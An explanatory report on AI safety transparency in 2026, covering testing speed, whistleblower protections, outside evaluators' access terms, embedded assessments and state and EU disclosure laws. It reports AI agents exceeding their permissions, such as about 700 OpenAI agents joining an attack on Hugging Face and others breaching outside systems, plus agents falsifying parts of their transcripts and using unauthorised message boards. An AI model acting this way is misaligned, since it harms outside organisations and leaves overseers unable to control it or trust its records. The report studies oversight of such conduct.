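OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the *Financial Times* that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI said automation and other efficiencies had made its testing faster. This explanation is reasonable for automated tests, which may need only more computing power to finish sooner, but less convincing for expert testers, who need time to think of new ways to misuse a model. Still, the comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because testers of o3 could reuse methods that earlier testers had to invent.

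The eight people are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the testing each one saw. But OpenAI agreed that testing had become faster and disputed only that it had become worse. A company could help readers judge the quality of its testing by stating in each system card when each group of testers received the model and how much the model changed afterwards. The reports also cover only one period at one company. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra for further testing, so competition does not always cut testing short.

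### What keeps employees quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to keep equity they had already earned. The policy became public in May of that year, and whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. OpenAI has since dropped the policy, according to The Information.

Equity can discourage criticism even without such an agreement. An employee with $2 million in shares who thinks a disclosure would lower the share price by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 by speaking up, even if nobody retaliated. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that staff may censor themselves for this reason when outside reviewers interview them. They may also fear creating legal trouble for the company or breaching a confidentiality agreement. The paper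 recommends interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous and a clear explanation of what they may tell reviewers.

Employees who speak out also risk their careers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Speaking out harmed the career prospects of between 43% and 57% of them, and four received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. These cases may not be typical, because they come from outside AI and became well known. Cases where a company quietly fixed the problem an employee raised are unlikely to be included. But AI employees have mostly heard of well-known cases too, so these may still affect their decisions about whether to speak out.

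Employees may also be unsure whether the law protects them. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that California already prohibited retaliation against employees who reported violations of any law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. But much of what worries AI employees breaks no law. Someone who reported that a company had skipped a voluntary safety test it had promised to run might have had no protection, unless breaking the promise was itself unlawful.

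### The "Right to Warn" and what has changed

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower protections were insufficient because those protections focused on illegal activity. According to The Verge, they asked companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses, set up a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, and not retaliate against them.

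California and the EU have since introduced protections for AI employees. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, dates the EU's protections to August 2026. They cover different people and different concerns:

| Source of protection | Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Older California labour law | Any employee in the state | Violations of a law or regulation |
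| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | People who learn of a violation through their work, including contractors | Violations of the AI Act |

SB 53 partly addresses the letter's main complaint, because it protects reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. But this protection does not cover an engineer who sees a worrying result and has no role in managing risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had raised a similar question about contractors. The EU protects more people, but only if they have reason to believe that the company has broken the AI Act.

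SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This could help with the problem Toner described, because directors would hear about concerns from someone other than the chief executive. The channel will only help if employees trust it enough to use it.

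AI companies' whistleblowing policies vary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, although Google's code of conduct described ways to report concerns and prohibited retaliation. The institute also scored eight companies' policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Three companies scored 10 for explicitly protecting employees who report breaches of a frontier safety framework, and the other five scored zero. All eight scored zero for regular training and for independent certification of the reporting system. A zero may sometimes mean that a company had not published its rules.

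OpenAI published its revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) in January, after Anthropic took similar steps. The policy promises to protect employees from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith and tells managers to pass concerns on promptly. Eight months later, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the agents on the German wiki. If that is true, the policy did not prevent the pressure, though the employees did eventually speak. A company could give better evidence that its policy works by publishing how many concerns staff raised, how many it upheld and how long it took to handle them.

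The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that was campaigning for better internal whistleblowing channels.

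More employees now express their fears publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter of concern about AI in July 2026. That is a hundred times as many as signed the 2024 letter, but it is a poor measure of how safe employees feel speaking out, because signing a general warning with 1,300 colleagues carries much less personal risk than revealing one test result that an employer wants to hide.

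### What companies tell policymakers

Even when a finding leaves the laboratory, a company's policy staff may decide how to present it to officials. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* through 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, five people in academia or research, six in US civil society and four in European think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

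In nine of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influenced policy through "information management", which mostly meant withholding important information. For example, OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. Companies also did not say what their training data contained, and claimed to have no information about working conditions at the firms that supplied it. One think-tank executive said that developers could also stall when officials asked questions. Companies also volunteered examples of responsible use, which made regulation seem less necessary.

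Experts mentioned agenda-setting more often, in 15 interviews. A company can tell officials the truth and still steer them towards the questions it prefers to answer. The former congressional staffer said that companies liked to argue about technical details, where they had far more data than anyone else. Officials also hear from companies more than from their critics. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

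The interviews show how people who deal with AI companies see them, but not how often companies withhold information. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible methods of influence, which probably prompted some answers, and nobody from a developer was there to give another explanation. But the experts were not all hostile to industry, and most did not think it had already captured US policy, meaning bent it to serve companies at the public's expense. The interviews also predate SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers, so officials who then had to rely on voluntary answers can now sometimes demand them.

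### Surveys of laboratory staff

A survey could reach the many employees who never testify or talk to a journalist. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys in which AI employees said they feared retaliation, but their answers do not show how common this fear is among all staff.

AIWI has been running an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board. The questions cover whether staff know of problems they could raise, what stops them from doing so, which channels they have and how companies assess their concerns. AIWI does not appear to have published any results yet.

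AIWI has to protect respondents and check that they work at these companies. It records no network addresses and lets people leave out their employer's name. To detect impostors, it looks at how respondents reached the survey and asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It cannot choose a random sample because it has no list of employees.

Voluntary responses could badly distort survey results. If 20% of staff distrust their company's reporting channels and are three times as likely as other staff to take part, they would make up 43% of respondents. The survey could also understate distrust if the most frightened employees did not respond because they doubted the promise of anonymity. A company could survey its entire staff and get a better response rate, but employees might not tell their employer that they were afraid of it. An outside body could draw a random sample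 from the full staff list and keep individual answers from management, but it would need the company's cooperation or a legal power to require it.

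## What outside evaluators can see and publish

An employee who notices a problem may be afraid to report it, and outsiders who hear about it may be unable to check it. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's models and records could help with both, but the developer usually has to grant that access and can set conditions on it.

The developer and the outside evaluator have to agree who chooses the questions, which models, logs and staff the evaluator can examine, who pays, what the developer can remove from the report and who controls the final text. A developer can get a favourable report without editing it, by ruling out awkward questions or supplying only some of the logs. A right to remove trade secrets is also very different from a right to approve the conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public could rarely see these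 terms, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the July attack on Hugging Face while its own investigation was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) details the terms of their work. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices.

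Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The question was reasonable, though its answer might shift some of the blame away from the model. The investigators found that the design had contributed, because many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed.

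OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

These limits excluded important events that OpenAI had already publicly disclosed, including agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training in May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators also did not explicitly mention the agents' posts on the German wiki. They noted only in a footnote that, according to several OpenAI researchers, agents had shown a general tendency to create such message boards since at least May.

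OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agent runs, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To look for gaps, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the runs that had produced them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is much better than taking a company's word that its records are complete, although it relied on messages that OpenAI had also supplied.

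The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. They therefore could not test how the model would behave in other circumstances.

The transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They also warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, which might have made their own account too charitable.

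The public still learned from the investigation that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than steal its answers. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so a developer's logs may not be a reliable record of what its agents did.

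OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It drew partly on this work, so agreement between the two reports is not always independent confirmation. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check its claims.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except descriptions of the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments.

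At the top of the report, the investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One note marks missing context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the cuts matter without learning what the developer cut, but they have to trust the evaluators' judgement of what was important.

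### A government institute investigates its own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had much more control over the evidence in its August 2026 report, because the incident happened during its own tests. It had chosen the tasks, run the models on its own systems and kept the records. According to the *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. AISI named the models responsible, and its figures imply that the ten comprised nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

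These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI admitted several mistakes. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent to have no permitted way to succeed. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also published a 35-page technical report, which gives five possible reasons for the agents' behaviour.

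AISI therefore did not need a developer's permission to see the logs, but it was investigating an incident it had helped to cause. An institute in that position might prefer to blame the models. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, though the two organisations had not yet settled its scope. Tests like AISI's also cannot show what happens inside a developer, and being able to see this was the main advantage of METR's visit to OpenAI.

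### Four levels of publication

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, distinguish four levels of publication:

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Developers risk least, so they may be more willing to take part | No public pressure to fix problems |
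| A statement that a review occurred | The developer, purpose and dates | The review is no longer secret, but its findings stay private | Readers may mistake the review for approval |
| A summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Less work, and less risk of revealing secrets | Readers cannot check the evidence, and the two sides may disagree about what to include |
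| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | Readers can judge the conclusions, and other developers can learn from them | More delay, more redactions and a greater risk of exposing weaknesses |

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a summary might omit, for example, a near miss that caused no harm but revealed an important weakness.

A contract can also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a hesitant developer to take part, but it should make readers suspicious when only the purpose and dates are published. If one review in five found a serious problem, and developers blocked half of those reports but only a tenth of the others, 56% of the blocked reports would contain a serious problem. Readers who knew this would treat missing findings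 as bad news, as in Grossman's model, but others might find the published statement reassuring.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would control the text and say whether any cuts affected the conclusions.

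A long report can still fall short of this standard. METR's report on OpenAI was detailed, but OpenAI had a very broad right to redact it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, but Charnock and colleagues note that the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

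### What readers need to know about an evaluation

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

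The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each subject, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but 0.35 for the auditors' access and 0.15 for their selection and payment. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and AISI scored zero on selection and payment, though these scores do not show that the evaluators had conflicts of interest. METR's account of its terms at OpenAI was a considerable improvement on these reports.

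Government institutes that test AI have also published advice for evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is part of a series by members of an international network of these institutes. It recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and their relationship with the developer.

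ISED's advice is more specific than the audit card about what to withhold: dangerous test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and questions that future models might learn from if they were public. ISED also suggests giving governments and other trusted bodies more detail than the public, and telling developers about weaknesses they need to fix. However, ISED treats withholding as the evaluator's decision and doesn't address what to do when the developer wants to remove something the evaluator would have published.

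### What became of the September pledges

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a continuing arrangement, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's risk assessors. Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

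Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-level access and would publish its results. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.

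Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that during negotiations Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication, though a source said Anthropic later became more open.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The details below also come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026):

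| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
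| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the agents on the German wiki, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

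Apollo's terms include an unusual rule that it can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony it might want to suppress, and asking for confirmation could reveal who had talked.

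Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He seems right, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without a list of approved names. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, at least with METR. Neither programme appears to have produced a public report yet, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March 2027.

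### Whether evaluators soften their findings

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not be invited back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this pressure, writing that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They said these concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission is credible because it could only hurt their reputation for independence, but readers cannot tell from it which passages they would have written differently.

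Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent of the companies it assesses. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and let it use their models for free, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company involvement because anyone can download them, but it could not do the same with an unreleased OpenAI model.

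Evaluators who publish their terms can help readers judge how far to trust them. Charnock and colleagues propose further safeguards, such as a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or a competitor, and checks by colleagues who do not work inside the company. They also suggest rotating evaluators, though new ones would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and few people have the necessary expertise. Disclosing past connections is more practical than banning them all, which would exclude many of the best candidates. Readers would want to know, for example, that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor.

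AISI's report suggests that evaluators who depend on developers can still publish unfavourable findings. AISI needs developers' cooperation to test models without the usual safeguards, yet it publicly attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's model. But a company would probably find it harder to deny access to a government institute than to a nonprofit. Unless the law requires an audit, a nonprofit's access will remain insecure as long as the developer can choose its evaluators and decline to renew their contracts.

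## Disclosure laws and what they have changed

A company that publishes safety information voluntarily can leave out whatever it likes. California's SB 53 has limited that freedom for the largest AI developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how developers can comply.

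### What the four laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's statute, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the text Illinois enacted. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and the news site Infobae (2026) describe New York's law as amended in March 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
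|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | A frontier safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same, plus a redacted annual audit from 2028 | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk |
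| What goes only to government | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Much the same | Much the same | Full frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
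| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

These laws give the public less information than readers of the table might expect. When a large developer releases a new model, the state laws require it to publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. But SB 53 does not specify which tests to run or require developers to report pre-mitigation results, margins of error or the number of attempts. A card with most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in 2025 could therefore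 comply. The laws do not require a public report when a developer deploys a model internally.

SB 53 addresses some of the ways a developer can mislead readers. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a company that sincerely believed the results of a weak test.

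The state laws also differ in when the deadline starts. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. In Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and New York uses a similar test. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency and later said it had been completing its investigation. Under the Illinois law, a company could not wait that long to report an incident that met the definition. None of these laws shortens the time before anyone at the company notices an incident, which accounted for most of the delay in several of the 2026 cases.

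California's penalties are small compared with Europe's. A European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Indian Express reports EU fines of up to 7% of turnover, but those are for banned uses of AI. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut these to $1 million and $3 million when it amended the law. The Californian and Illinois penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer would not risk one of these fines if it hid a critical safety incident, even though it must also report such incidents.

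Illinois requires an annual audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These terms are stricter than most that outside evaluators have negotiated for themselves, although the developer still chooses its auditor.

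However, the audit checks compliance only with the part of the act that covers frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate part. An auditor might discover an unreported incident when checking whether the developer followed its own procedures, but the act does not require the auditor to look for one.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was a "critical safety incident"

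SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part during a hacking test, is among the most serious AI incidents on record. It still does not clearly fit any of the four:

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Whether the attack fits |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury | No, because it injured nobody |
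| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently not, because the law defines such risks by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No; OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

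Only the fourth category can cover a near miss, and it can reasonably be argued to cover this attack. METR and Redwood's investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception of its own staff. But a model can leave a test environment without deceiving its developer. OpenAI could also argue that agents trying to learn how a test was scored did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law does not define "materially", and the developer is the first to decide whether its own case qualifies.

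Most of the other 2026 breakouts fit the definition even less well. The Medicare breach, the visa applications and the false murder tip injured nobody, and there is no public evidence that the models involved deceived their developers in the way the fourth category requires. On a natural reading, the first three categories would also exclude an agent that destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone.

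SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, and a narrow definition of what must be reported saves officials from sorting through trivial errors. But a breakout that does little damage can reveal the same weakness as a very damaging one. If developers have to report only after people have died, officials will learn of the weakness too late to prevent those deaths. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would have covered most of the 2026 breakouts without requiring anyone to judge how close they came to a catastrophe.

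Changing which incidents SB 53 covers would probably need new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update three of the law's definitions, but these determine only which models and developers it covers.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also depends mainly on harm. The AI Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that the attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. The code of practice gives companies five days to report such a breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia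 indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

### The EU's inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office before announcing it publicly, so probably within about a day of discovering its own role. It may not have been required to report the attack. But the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews.

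On 29 August, the AI Office sent leading developers formal requests about model security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, later said that the companies had answered and that the office had followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates the follow-up to Friday 6 November, while Bloomberg's later account places it in October.

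Virkkunen told ECO that the office had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture of how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her last point is consistent with the incident chronologies, and it means that a duty to report will miss incidents the companies don't know about.

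Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though these could slip to January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The requests had not yet led to formal proceedings, a finding that either company broke the law, or a fine, although several outlets had been calling the matter an investigation since October.

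The companies could contest any case on the ground that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official argues that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and says this happened with Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this.

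Both sides can find support in the Act. Hardwareluxx notes that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, but OpenAI did not plan a real-world test. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to do this. The Commission could then base its case on OpenAI's preparations instead of on the attack. The companies might reply that Article 55 does not apply to a model that has never been on the market.

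Whatever its outcome, the inquiry shows the value of being able to ask further questions. The AI Office can demand documents, and companies risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no comparable powers to investigate them.

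### Compliance with SB 53 so far

After nearly a year of SB 53, there is little public evidence about how well it works. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework and whether its transparency report came out by the release date. But the legislature noted that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of these documents does not show that the law changed much. A better measure would be whether developers with late or missing reports in 2025 published on time in 2026. A delay like Google's for Gemini 2.5 would now break the law if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

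Under SB 53, California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, employees' reports or summaries of risks from internal use, so these more sensitive reports are secret. California's Office of Emergency Services must instead publish an annual report with anonymous, combined figures on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027 and is not yet listed on the office's page for these reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

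If that first report counts no critical safety incidents, it could be because none happened, because developers did not report them, or because events like the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the definition. The office could help readers tell these explanations apart by also publishing how many reports it received and how many it rejected for falling outside the definition. Members of the public can submit reports too, and a rejected report from a victim would be especially informative.

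SB 53 also lacks a systematic way to verify compliance, as the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The attorney general would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. ARI wanted stronger federal rules, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of California's law, but the text of the law supports this criticism.

Supporters of the law also think it needs more work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended that governments "trust but verify", with developers designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and government bodies checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide by Ziosi and 12 others to putting this into practice, calls SB 53 a critical first step but argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.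 Since then, one author of the guide has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a direct interest in the outcome.

New York may be better able to check what developers report. Its new oversight office can issue regulations and charge developers fees to fund its work, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Infobae reports that a research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will test advanced systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. Large developers must also register by 1 January 2027, through a portal that the state opened in November, so officials will know which companies to question.

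The effect of SB 53 will be hard to isolate, even with good data. In the law's first year, the EU gained enforcement powers, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have made companies more open. The law also covers too few companies for a useful comparison between those just above and just below its revenue threshold.

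### Federal proposals and voluntary schemes

The US has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. In September 2026, Reuters described the laws that might apply to particular cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people about certain breaches of their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about the safety of its products.

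A model that behaved alarmingly in a test might trigger none of these duties. The Medicare breach probably would not trigger them either, since OpenAI is not a listed company and its agent apparently obtained no medical records.

Members of Congress have proposed a law that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight before anyone has been harmed. It would cover many of the events that the state laws leave out. Another Senate proposal would create a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. As of mid-September, neither had become law.

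In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Agreeing to audits does not commit a company to telling the public or a victim about an incident. The voluntary federal reporting channels that opened in October and OpenAI's own scheme for publishing cases of misbehaviour are more relevant to disclosure, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring either.

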